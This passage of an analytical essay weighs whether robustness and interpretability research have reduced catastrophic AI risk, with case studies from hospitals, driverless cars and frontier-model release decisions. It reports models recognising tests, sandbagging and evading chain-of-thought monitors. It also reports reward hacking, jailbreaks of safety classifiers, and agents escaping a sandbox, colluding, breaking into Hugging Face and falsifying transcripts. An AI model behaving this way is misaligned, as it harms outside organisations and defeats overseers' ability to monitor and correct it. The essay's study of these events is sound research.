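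The new version still varies a great deal between hospitals. Michigan misses 40% of cases at a threshold of 14, and would miss more at Emory's threshold of 37. False alarms are common at every hospital, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The scores also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because they count a patient as a success if any prediction before onset was high enough. Michigan's score falls from 0.82 to 0.72 when each prediction over the whole stay is judged separately.

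The comparison between the versions may also be biased towards the new one, because doctors saw its alerts but not the old version's. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that then count as evidence of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which makes this less of a concern.

More data from the hospital where the model is used, a better definition of the target, and ordinary modelling changes could each explain the improvement. Epic made all these changes at once, and every site had tuned the new version to its own patients, so the study cannot separate their effects. There is no sign that a specialised method from the research on unseen domains caused the improvement. Training on local records mostly avoids the problem those methods were meant to solve.

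Published research may also have led to improvements. Outside tests exposed weaknesses in the first version, and the second addressed several of them, although nobody has shown that the tests prompted the redesign. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction models generally score lower in outside studies than in the company's own figures, so testing remains necessary. The second version has also spread slowly. In August 2025, almost three years after its release, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

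### Driverless cars on familiar and unfamiliar roads

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the more impressive record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 3 instead of about 58. Allowing for chance with so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

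Waymo produced the figures itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and it publishes the data so that others can check them. The human benchmark comes from police records and accounts for where in each city the cars drive. If Waymo cannot get a police report in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown, which might leave a few serious crashes out of the count. Human drivers fail to report some crashes, which would make the benchmark too low and Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

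The larger limitation is where the cars drive. Analysts object that the data cover only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where one of Waymo's recent problems arose. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It then filed two recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

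One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that fault. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal but then briefly lost its view of the officer.

Waymo's vehicles' behavior around school buses has been harder to fix. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could pass a stopped bus with its red lights flashing. In Austin, where the school district recorded 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Most of the incidents that NHTSA is now reviewing happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received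 no citations since March 2026.

A self-driving car can be much safer than a person on average and still fail in unusual situations that most people handle easily. Average safety matters a great deal to a taxi company, which can take its cars off the freeway while it works on a fault. A good average is less reassuring for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

Waymo mostly credits data and engineering for its record. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a cycle in which software flags poor driving from real trips, engineers generate better alternatives for training, and a simulator tests the result. A separate layer of software on each car checks the route the main model proposes. Waymo argues there is "simply no substitute" for large amounts of real driverless experience. But Waymo (2026) says its software has also driven billions of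 miles in simulation, where it can practise rare events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the use of several types of sensor indispensable. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president said that systems in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands did not meet the company's safety standard. Tesla, a competitor, is betting on such a system, using only cameras. Axios points out that Waymo's recommended standards would favour its own head start.

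Waymo does not credit any published robustness method in its 2025 account, but some of its engineering resembles ideas from the research. For example, a layer that checks each route serves a similar purpose to the safe fallback Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. General progress in AI also contributed, as one component draws on Google's Gemini model to interpret rare scenes. That component might suggest turning around if a vehicle ahead is on fire, even when the lane is clear. Waymo has not published crash rates with and without each of these parts, so outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

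### Induction heads and the design of new models

Research on induction heads is a good test case for capability spillover, because later researchers stated what they took from it. An induction head is a circuit that copies earlier patterns in a text. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied these circuits in transformers, the design behind most language models.

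A transformer uses an operation called attention to compare every token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text. They need much less computation on long texts but had been worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two artificial tasks to investigate why. In the induction head task, a model has to recall the token that came after a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The researchers compared two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, with attention and with their new design, H3.

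| Method | Correct on the induction head task | Correct on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100% | 100% |

The failures suggested that the older models were bad at remembering a token after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a text. H3 adds both abilities. It makes three versions of the input, Q, K and V, and computes

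output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. SSM_shift remembers the most recent tokens. When "2" arrives just after "a", the inner multiplication lets it through to SSM_diag, a longer-lasting memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication releases the "2".

The change helped with real text. H3 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 21.0, compared with 24.9 and 24.0 for the older state space models and 20.6 for a transformer. Combining H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, with a score of 19.6.

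Fu and colleagues credit Olsson and colleagues with the argument that abilities like these account for most of a transformer's capacity to learn from its prompt. They cite a different source for the associative recall task and took the multiplications from linear attention, an existing technique. Interpretability research helped them decide what to build, but most of the components came from other work.

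Hyena, a later design that includes H3 as a special case, also drew on interpretability research. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and cite Olsson and colleagues among others. They used the tasks to identify three properties of attention worth copying, and made the tasks harder to find where alternatives to attention failed. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. On sequences of about 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran a hundred times as fast as a highly optimised form of attention.

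This is capability spillover, because research on understanding models helped people design more efficient ones. Its size is much less certain. The researchers might have found the same weakness without Olsson's work, since tests of associative recall also revealed it. The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020, so these experiments do not show that the research sped up the arrival of the most powerful systems.

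### When a commercial method could also reduce catastrophic risk

A method that companies pay for may still help prevent catastrophes. For example, a bank might buy an alarm that detects changes in its pool of loan applicants, and the same kind of alarm could alert the operators of a far more powerful system that conditions had changed.

Whether a method could help prevent a catastrophe depends more on how it works than on who buys it. Epic's local training requires records of patients who have already had sepsis at that hospital, and Waymo's cycle of improvement depends on mistakes that people survive and engineers can study. Neither approach would be much use against a catastrophe that nobody could recover from. A drift alarm could give a warning before the first failure if the change shows up in the data it monitors.

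## Evidence from frontier models and their release decisions

If interpretability or robustness research has lowered the risk of catastrophe, the effect should be easiest to see at the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. These companies decide how to train a model and whether to release it. They usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested the model and what safeguards they added. To count as having reduced the risk, a method should pass three steps:

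1. It found or blocked a dangerous behaviour.
2. The result changed a decision about training or release.
3. Behavioural testing alone would have missed the behaviour.

A finding that fails the second step is knowledge that nobody acted on. The third step excludes cases in which the company could have learned the same thing by watching the model's behavior. This third step needs adjusting for safeguards that work after release, because no test can block a live request. Those safeguards should be compared with whatever others the company would have used instead.

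The test is strict, and failing it is only weak evidence that a method is useless, because companies do not publish every decision and have no reason to change one when a model is safe.

### Models that recognise tests

A good score on a safety test means little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers looked for this problem inside the model. Over the course of training, honeypots (invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) increasingly activated certain internal features, including one the researchers labelled "fake or suspicious content". When they suppressed such features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

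In one honeypot scenario, the model ran an industrial site. Normally it said that it appeared to be in a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production even after learning that its actions were poisoning people downstream.

Suppressing a feature puts the model in an artificial state, so Anthropic also checked whether these features mattered without intervention. It ran 100 honeypot prompts ten times each on an earlier version of the model, because the final version produced too few responses that did not mention tests. Among the earlier version's responses that did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly, and most of the variation had other causes.

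Anthropic concluded that the model probably improved on tests during training partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic could not have learned this from the scores, which recorded only better behaviour. The finding therefore partly passes the third step, although anyone reading the responses could already see that the model often suspected a test.

It does not pass the second. Even with the features suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved roughly as well as Anthropic's previous models or better, and the company released it. The experiment was still useful because it could have counted against the release, but it supported the existing plan. Anthropic recommended more realistic tests and said that examining a model's internals should become standard in pre-release testing.

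Anthropic did make a decision because its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised that it was being tested. According to a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. However, this was a decision about what to publish, and the evidence of recognition was that the model openly said it was being tested.

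### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1

Later models made the internal evidence more valuable, because they could recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. But in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic warned that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case. According to AllThings.How's summary of the system card, the model mentioned a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the basic behavioural audit. Yet when researchers suppressed its internal recognition of tests, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models. The model's written output alone would have given a company little reason to worry. Anthropic said the finding needed more work, but released the model before fully resolving it. This case satisfies the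 third step better than Sonnet 4.5 does, though both models were released.

Anthropic also started using interpretability during training, when it could still change the model. Hugo Bowne-Anderson describes in *Section 4b* how, for Claude Mythos Preview, it built an automated system that periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged those with high activity in features for reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task), deception and distress. The system found two cases in which the model tried to remove traces of what it had done. This helped because nobody could read every transcript by hand. Whether it passes the third step depends on whether another language model reading the same transcripts would also have found the two cases.

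For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers weapons, automated AI research and the risk of serious misalignment. The model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview had. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as still rating the overall alignment risk "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Another LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions were more confident than its methods justified. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and notes that the models judging the results came largely from the same family, so they might share its blind spots.

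In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability evidence suggested the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Behavioural testing had revealed the actions, but it would have been a poor way to tell a knowing violation from a mistake. The difference matters for training because teaching a model which actions are harmful may fix mistakes but would do little if the model already knows.

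A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic was less confident in its September assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it attributed the extra uncertainty to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

Over about a year, examining a model's internals went from an experiment to a routine part of Anthropic's testing. It produced evidence that test scores could not. It is hard to find a clear example of Anthropic delaying, restricting or retraining a model because of that evidence. Perhaps none of the findings was serious enough to justify it. Anthropic's assessment that the risk was very low fits that explanation, but it depended partly on tests the models could recognise as tests.

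### Blocking help with weapons

The evidence that research affected releases is stronger for robustness, mainly because of classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate models that check what a user asks and what the chatbot answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built one such system. Researchers wrote rules about which content to allow and which to block, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them.

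Of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get past the safeguards, 86% succeeded against a version of Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% against one with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Someone trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers. If each of ten questions had an independent 4.4% chance of being answered, a person who asked each one once would almost never get all ten answers. A universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly every question, removes that protection, so testers look for those specifically. In an early trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get an earlier version to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened an improved version to the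 public for a week, four people passed all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that this took much longer on some newer models. Such safeguards probably stop many people with little skill or patience, but they are less likely to stop a well-resourced group.

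In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help people trying to make such weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included classifiers. Anthropic applied the same standard to Sonnet 4.5. This is the best case for the second step so far, and the 86% figure suggests that training the model to refuse would not have been enough by itself.

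But the classifiers made it easier to decide to release a more capable model. They reduced the risk compared with releasing Opus 4 unprotected, but may have increased it compared with not releasing the model at all, since it had other dangerous uses that the classifiers did not cover. No one has shown that the classifiers stopped an attack that would otherwise have happened.

The success is also consistent with the pessimism of Javier Rando and his colleagues about securing chatbots in general, because the classifiers cover a narrow subject on which people can mostly agree what to block, and they leave the chatbot itself as easy to mislead as before.

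Interpretability research has since reduced the compute that such safeguards need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies partly on linear probes of the model's internal activity. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the baseline classifier and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests. At Google, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The probes at first failed under a distribution shift from short texts to long ones, and fixing this required new designs and more varied training data. The work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

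These probes block dangerous requests in real products. On the third step, though, their main contribution is lower cost, because a language model that reads the text could catch many of the same requests. The lower cost still matters because it makes a company more likely to check every conversation. As in the earlier experiments, a probe trained on users' harmful requests might not detect the model's own harmful plans.

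### Reading what a model writes

OpenAI has relied more on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. This fits a broad definition of interpretability, because it helps people understand how the model reached a decision. But the reasoning is also model output, so the method resembles behavioural testing too.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled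 for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI gave reasons not to overstate this. Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considered Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

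The last figure is harder to interpret if the flags depended partly on written reasoning. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved in 100 tasks, but the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases and only 40 of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement may well be real, but a drop in monitorability makes flag counts weaker evidence of it.

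OpenAI released Astra anyway and added monitoring to every external use in which the model operates tools. It said the results showed the importance of having ways to audit a model "beyond examining the model’s chain of thought". This is close to the argument for mechanistic interpretability, but the overview reports no results from testing Astra's internal activity. The monitorability finding therefore shows a need for interpretability methods but gives no evidence that they already work.

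The need for interpretability research could grow if models write down less of their reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work without writing anything down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

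### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sent staff to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an improvised message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

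OpenAI attributes its agents' failure partly to unfamiliar conditions, a concern of robustness research. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the message board put the models outside their usual training conditions, since agents with separate tasks were not supposed to meet. It calls the incident an outlier that needed several unusual circumstances at once.

The conditions were more familiar than that suggests. The main model involved had trained while an earlier unintended message board existed. In rare cases, its agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit came from training agents to work together using an official tool, then carried over to situations without it. That resembles goal misgeneralization, except that some of the rewards were wrong.

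Faulty tasks also contributed. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and METR says many of the agents on the board had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in.

Training incentives are the explanation with the most evidence. During training, one agent found a way to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and was rewarded for the result. OpenAI's reviews found that complex cheating, probing of its systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication all increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. This fits the idea that training taught the model to behave this way, but other things also change during training. Training a comparable model without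 the faulty tasks and rewards would be a better test.

METR and OpenAI describe the agents' motive a little differently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the search for solutions online as a primary motive, while METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the answer they needed but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so their efforts could not have improved their scores.

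Better robustness to new conditions would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because a model that had learned to cheat might have cheated just as reliably under familiar ones. But in a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software the company gives customers, so a safety test in one setting can be a very poor guide to behavior in another.

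### Before or after the event

OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before the incident but did not run them on these evaluations. Afterwards, it found them very effective at flagging what had happened. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate the system's effectiveness, because investigators had used what they learned from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

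People had also seen warning signs without reading any reasoning. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without authorisation. In June, a security tool raised an alert about the same test, and OpenAI says its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as failures to act. The problem was who reported what and who had the authority to stop a test, and a better interpretability method would not have solved it.

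Written reasoning was very useful to investigators after the event. METR relied mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. This was far too much for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

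The investigators could learn a lot from the text because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the scorer. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but joined it anyway. A model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have been much harder to investigate, and OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that newer models are better at this. Methods that examine internal activity could pass the third step when a model's reasoning omits such thoughts, provided they work on a model that nobody has built to misbehave.

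OpenAI changed its training decisions in response to the incident. It paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings in late August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The analysis of written reasoning helped determine what the new training should discourage, but only after the damage had occurred, and the behaviour was already visible in other ways.

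The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside researchers to investigate the worst incidents more deeply, with the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. With that access, researchers could test interpretability more fairly by checking whether a model's internal activity reveals the behaviour before its written reasoning does, and how often the same signal appears in harmless work.

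The clearest case of a safety finding stopping a release came in September 2026. OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The finding passes the first two steps of the test. On the third, it cannot be credited to robustness or interpretability research, because the reported evidence was the model's behaviour in OpenAI's internal tests.

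## What researchers judge to be neglected, and the argument from commercial incentives

Researchers have to use their judgement to decide how much more work a field needs, because the answer depends on what advanced AI will require, and spending figures and experiments cannot settle it. Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, did this more openly than most in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he gave ten fields scores out of 10. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had written the post with almost no deference to other researchers.

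He used "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from posing risks as serious as human extinction. He scored each field on how much it would help with that, how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. Six of the ten fields are enough to show the pattern.

| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
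| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (theory of rational agents) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Critch used "neglect" differently from funders. His score compares the technical progress a field has made with the progress he thinks it needs, and he warned that it does not measure "buzz". If thousands of people worked on a problem and made no progress, he would score it as badly neglected, whereas a funder would call it crowded and perhaps intractable. His score of 8 for interpretability in 2015 is therefore compatible with the field being short of money, but is not evidence of it.

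### Why robustness scored so low

Critch's helpfulness score covers everything people would do with the research, including uses that make the world more dangerous. He expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to deploy more AI sooner. He also thought researchers in the field seldom reflected on how society works, and so failed to see the consequences of the technology they were helping to build.

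He thought robustness received a fair amount of attention because companies cannot sell products that fail whenever conditions change. But he thought it had been somewhat neglected in systems that learn from rewards, and he credited the improvement since 2015 partly to the growth of AI safety.

Interpretability scored much higher for helpfulness. Developers who understand their systems are less likely to misjudge them, and outsiders who understand them can more easily hold a company to account, perhaps before any harm occurs. Critch thought the most important benefit might be cooperation between rivals. Companies or countries that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to each other, and they would find it easier to agree on treaties if each could see what the other's systems were doing.

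He expected firms to close most of the gap in interpretability during the 2020s, because engineers who understand a model can improve it faster. He thought interpretability would become a crucial bottleneck in product development for many companies. He didn't entirely welcome this, and said he might lose enthusiasm for the field if all the work seemed to serve commercial or military goals.

### Christiano's and Shah's replies

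Paul Christiano, the researcher whose approach Karnofsky had listed in 2016, questioned Critch's account of how companies decide when to release a product. If a company releases a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better robustness research only brings the release date forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its combined reliability and speed are high enough.

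Suppose a product's reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year. Under Christiano's rule, the company releases the product when the two add up to 10. This happens in year five, with a reliability of 5. A new method that adds 2 points of reliability moves the release to year four, with a reliability of 6 and a speed of 4. Under Critch's rule, the company releases the product when reliability alone reaches 5, so the method moves the release from year five to year three and reliability at release is still 5.

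Critch accepted this description of the disagreement. He thought reliability mattered so much in real decisions that it could be treated as the only factor. Some later decisions fit his view, such as OpenAI's choice to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the company was willing to trade off at least one safety property.

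Christiano also disputed the low value Critch placed on robustness. Developers can check a safety property only before release but need it to hold afterwards, and he said that ensuring this was basically the goal of robustness research. On that view, the field addresses a central part of the problem, even if most of its customers only want a dependable product.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that he and Critch might agree about commercial incentives. Shah had estimated a risk of about 10% that AI systems that do not try to do what people want would cause an existentially bad failure, if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future. He thought the risk was that low mainly because companies already have strong reasons to prevent such failures. But he and Critch ranked the dangers differently. Critch worried more about governing many AI systems with many owners,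 while Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would cope.

Shah's figure also shows why strong incentives may not be enough. Someone who believes that a 10% risk of existential catastrophe would remain after companies had done everything their own interests require still has a very good reason to fund more work.

### Critch's forecasts in 2026

Critch's forecast for robustness looks about right for ordinary changes in conditions. Broad training data, local records and large amounts of driving experience brought big improvements, and companies paid for most of them because they wanted better products. The forecast looks too optimistic for the problem Christiano described. In the CoinRun experiments, existing detectors could not detect that the coin had moved, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in conditions that OpenAI says were outside the agents' usual training.

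His forecast for interpretability is harder to defend. Firms have found uses for it. Google runs probes in Gemini, Anthropic monitors internal features during training, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. But there is little sign that poor understanding became a crucial bottleneck, since companies kept releasing more capable models without being able to explain most of what happens inside them.

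A neglect score of 2 by 2030 would also require researchers to agree on what counts as success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of what mechanistic interpretability can contribute to safety, lists how to define a successful result as an open question and argues that evaluation methods and safety benchmarks are the field's most pressing problems. Critch may have been right that attention would grow but wrong about how quickly progress would follow.

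Publication data partly support his view of which areas get attention. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, which he expected to remain neglected, fell from 17.6% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%, as researchers turned to attacking and protecting chatbots.

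The number of interpretability papers probably still grew, even though their share fell. The total number of papers had to rise by about 70% to offset the falling share, and other counts suggest that it rose by much more. The 2020 starting point is uncertain, though, because its percentages could come from as few as 34 papers, and *Whose Safety?* marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable.

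### Why a firm might ignore a rare disaster

Critch's argument suggests that companies will solve any problem that stops them from selling products. A disaster that has never happened does not stop sales, so it needs separate treatment.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion runs an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected cost to society is $10 trillion / 1,000, or $10 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 trillion / 1,000, or $1 billion a year. In general, if p is the yearly chance of disaster, D the damage and V the value of the firm, then

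expected loss to society = p × D

expected loss to the firm ≤ p × min(D, V)

A precaution that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would leave society $7 billion a year better off. But it would leave the firm at least $2 billion a year worse off, so a firm that cared only about profit would not buy it.

Suppose the same system also fails a million times a year in ordinary use, and each failure costs the firm an average of $5,000 in refunds and lost business. The firm bears the whole $5 billion, so it will spend up to that amount to prevent these failures. That is five times the most it would spend on preventing the disaster, although the disaster costs society twice as much in expectation. An outsider who saw only the total budget might conclude that robustness was well funded.

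The gap widens as the disaster gets worse. With $100 trillion of harm at the same odds, society's expected loss rises to $100 billion a year, while the firm's limit stays at $1 billion.

This is compatible with Critch's low neglect score for robustness and close to his wider view. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), he described externalities, or harms to people outside a transaction, as the most likely source of existential risk. He was especially concerned about harms that arise when many AI systems and their owners compete, which no single firm would count as its own fault.

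### Liability, reputation and shared methods

The example assumes that a firm responsible for a disaster loses everything. Courts might make it pay much less, because victims would have to prove what caused the harm and several companies might share the blame. If the firm expected to pay for only 5% of the damage, it would face a loss of $500 billion, or an expected $500 million a year. Tougher liability rules could raise the expected loss to $1 billion a year but no further, since the firm has nothing else to lose. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could in principle charge the firm for the full risk, but it is doubtful that any of them could pay out $10 trillion. Rules that require precautions before any harm occurs do not depend on the firm's ability to pay afterwards.

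The firm also has to believe in the risk. If its managers think the chance is 1 in 100,000, they will put the expected loss at no more than $10 million a year, and they won't learn otherwise from a court case until it is too late.

Reputation gives companies a stronger reason to act when a small failure comes before a big one. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the pause probably cost it more than any damages it owed. A company that prevents embarrassing incidents may also prevent larger ones with the same cause. This protection fails if no small failure comes first, for example because the system behaves well until nobody can stop it.

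Competitors also suffer some of the damage to reputation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came from a meeting of scientists, companies and officials, warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere can create unease that keeps everyone from benefiting from a technology. A firm has little reason to count its rivals' losses when deciding how careful to be. But all firms gain if they share safety methods, and the document cites Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information.

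Each firm would rather use common tools than pay for them, so sharing does not happen by itself. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, by the AI security company Irregular, lists shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response practices among the most cost-effective priorities. It says the field lacks such tools, which is what one would expect if no single firm could capture the benefit of building them.

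For robustness, the most important assumption is that preventing everyday failures does nothing to prevent the disaster. Suppose instead that the methods the firm buys for everyday reliability also remove 60% of the disaster risk. Society's expected loss then falls from $10 billion a year to $4 billion, even if the firm never considers disasters. The firm would still spend no more than $400 million a year on the remaining risk.

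That 60% is much like s, the useful share of mainstream work, and it must differ between methods. According to the Singapore document, worries about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to wider use of AI agents, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for secure test environments, monitoring and ways to interrupt an agent. All of these could help against a system that had escaped control. But collecting more examples of common mistakes would help very little with a failure that leaves no chance to collect any.

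Critch suggested reading *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and said that it still reads perfectly well. This made the paper easier for mainstream researchers to accept. It also means that a company could adopt much of the paper's agenda for ordinary reasons, then stop once its products were reliable enough to sell.

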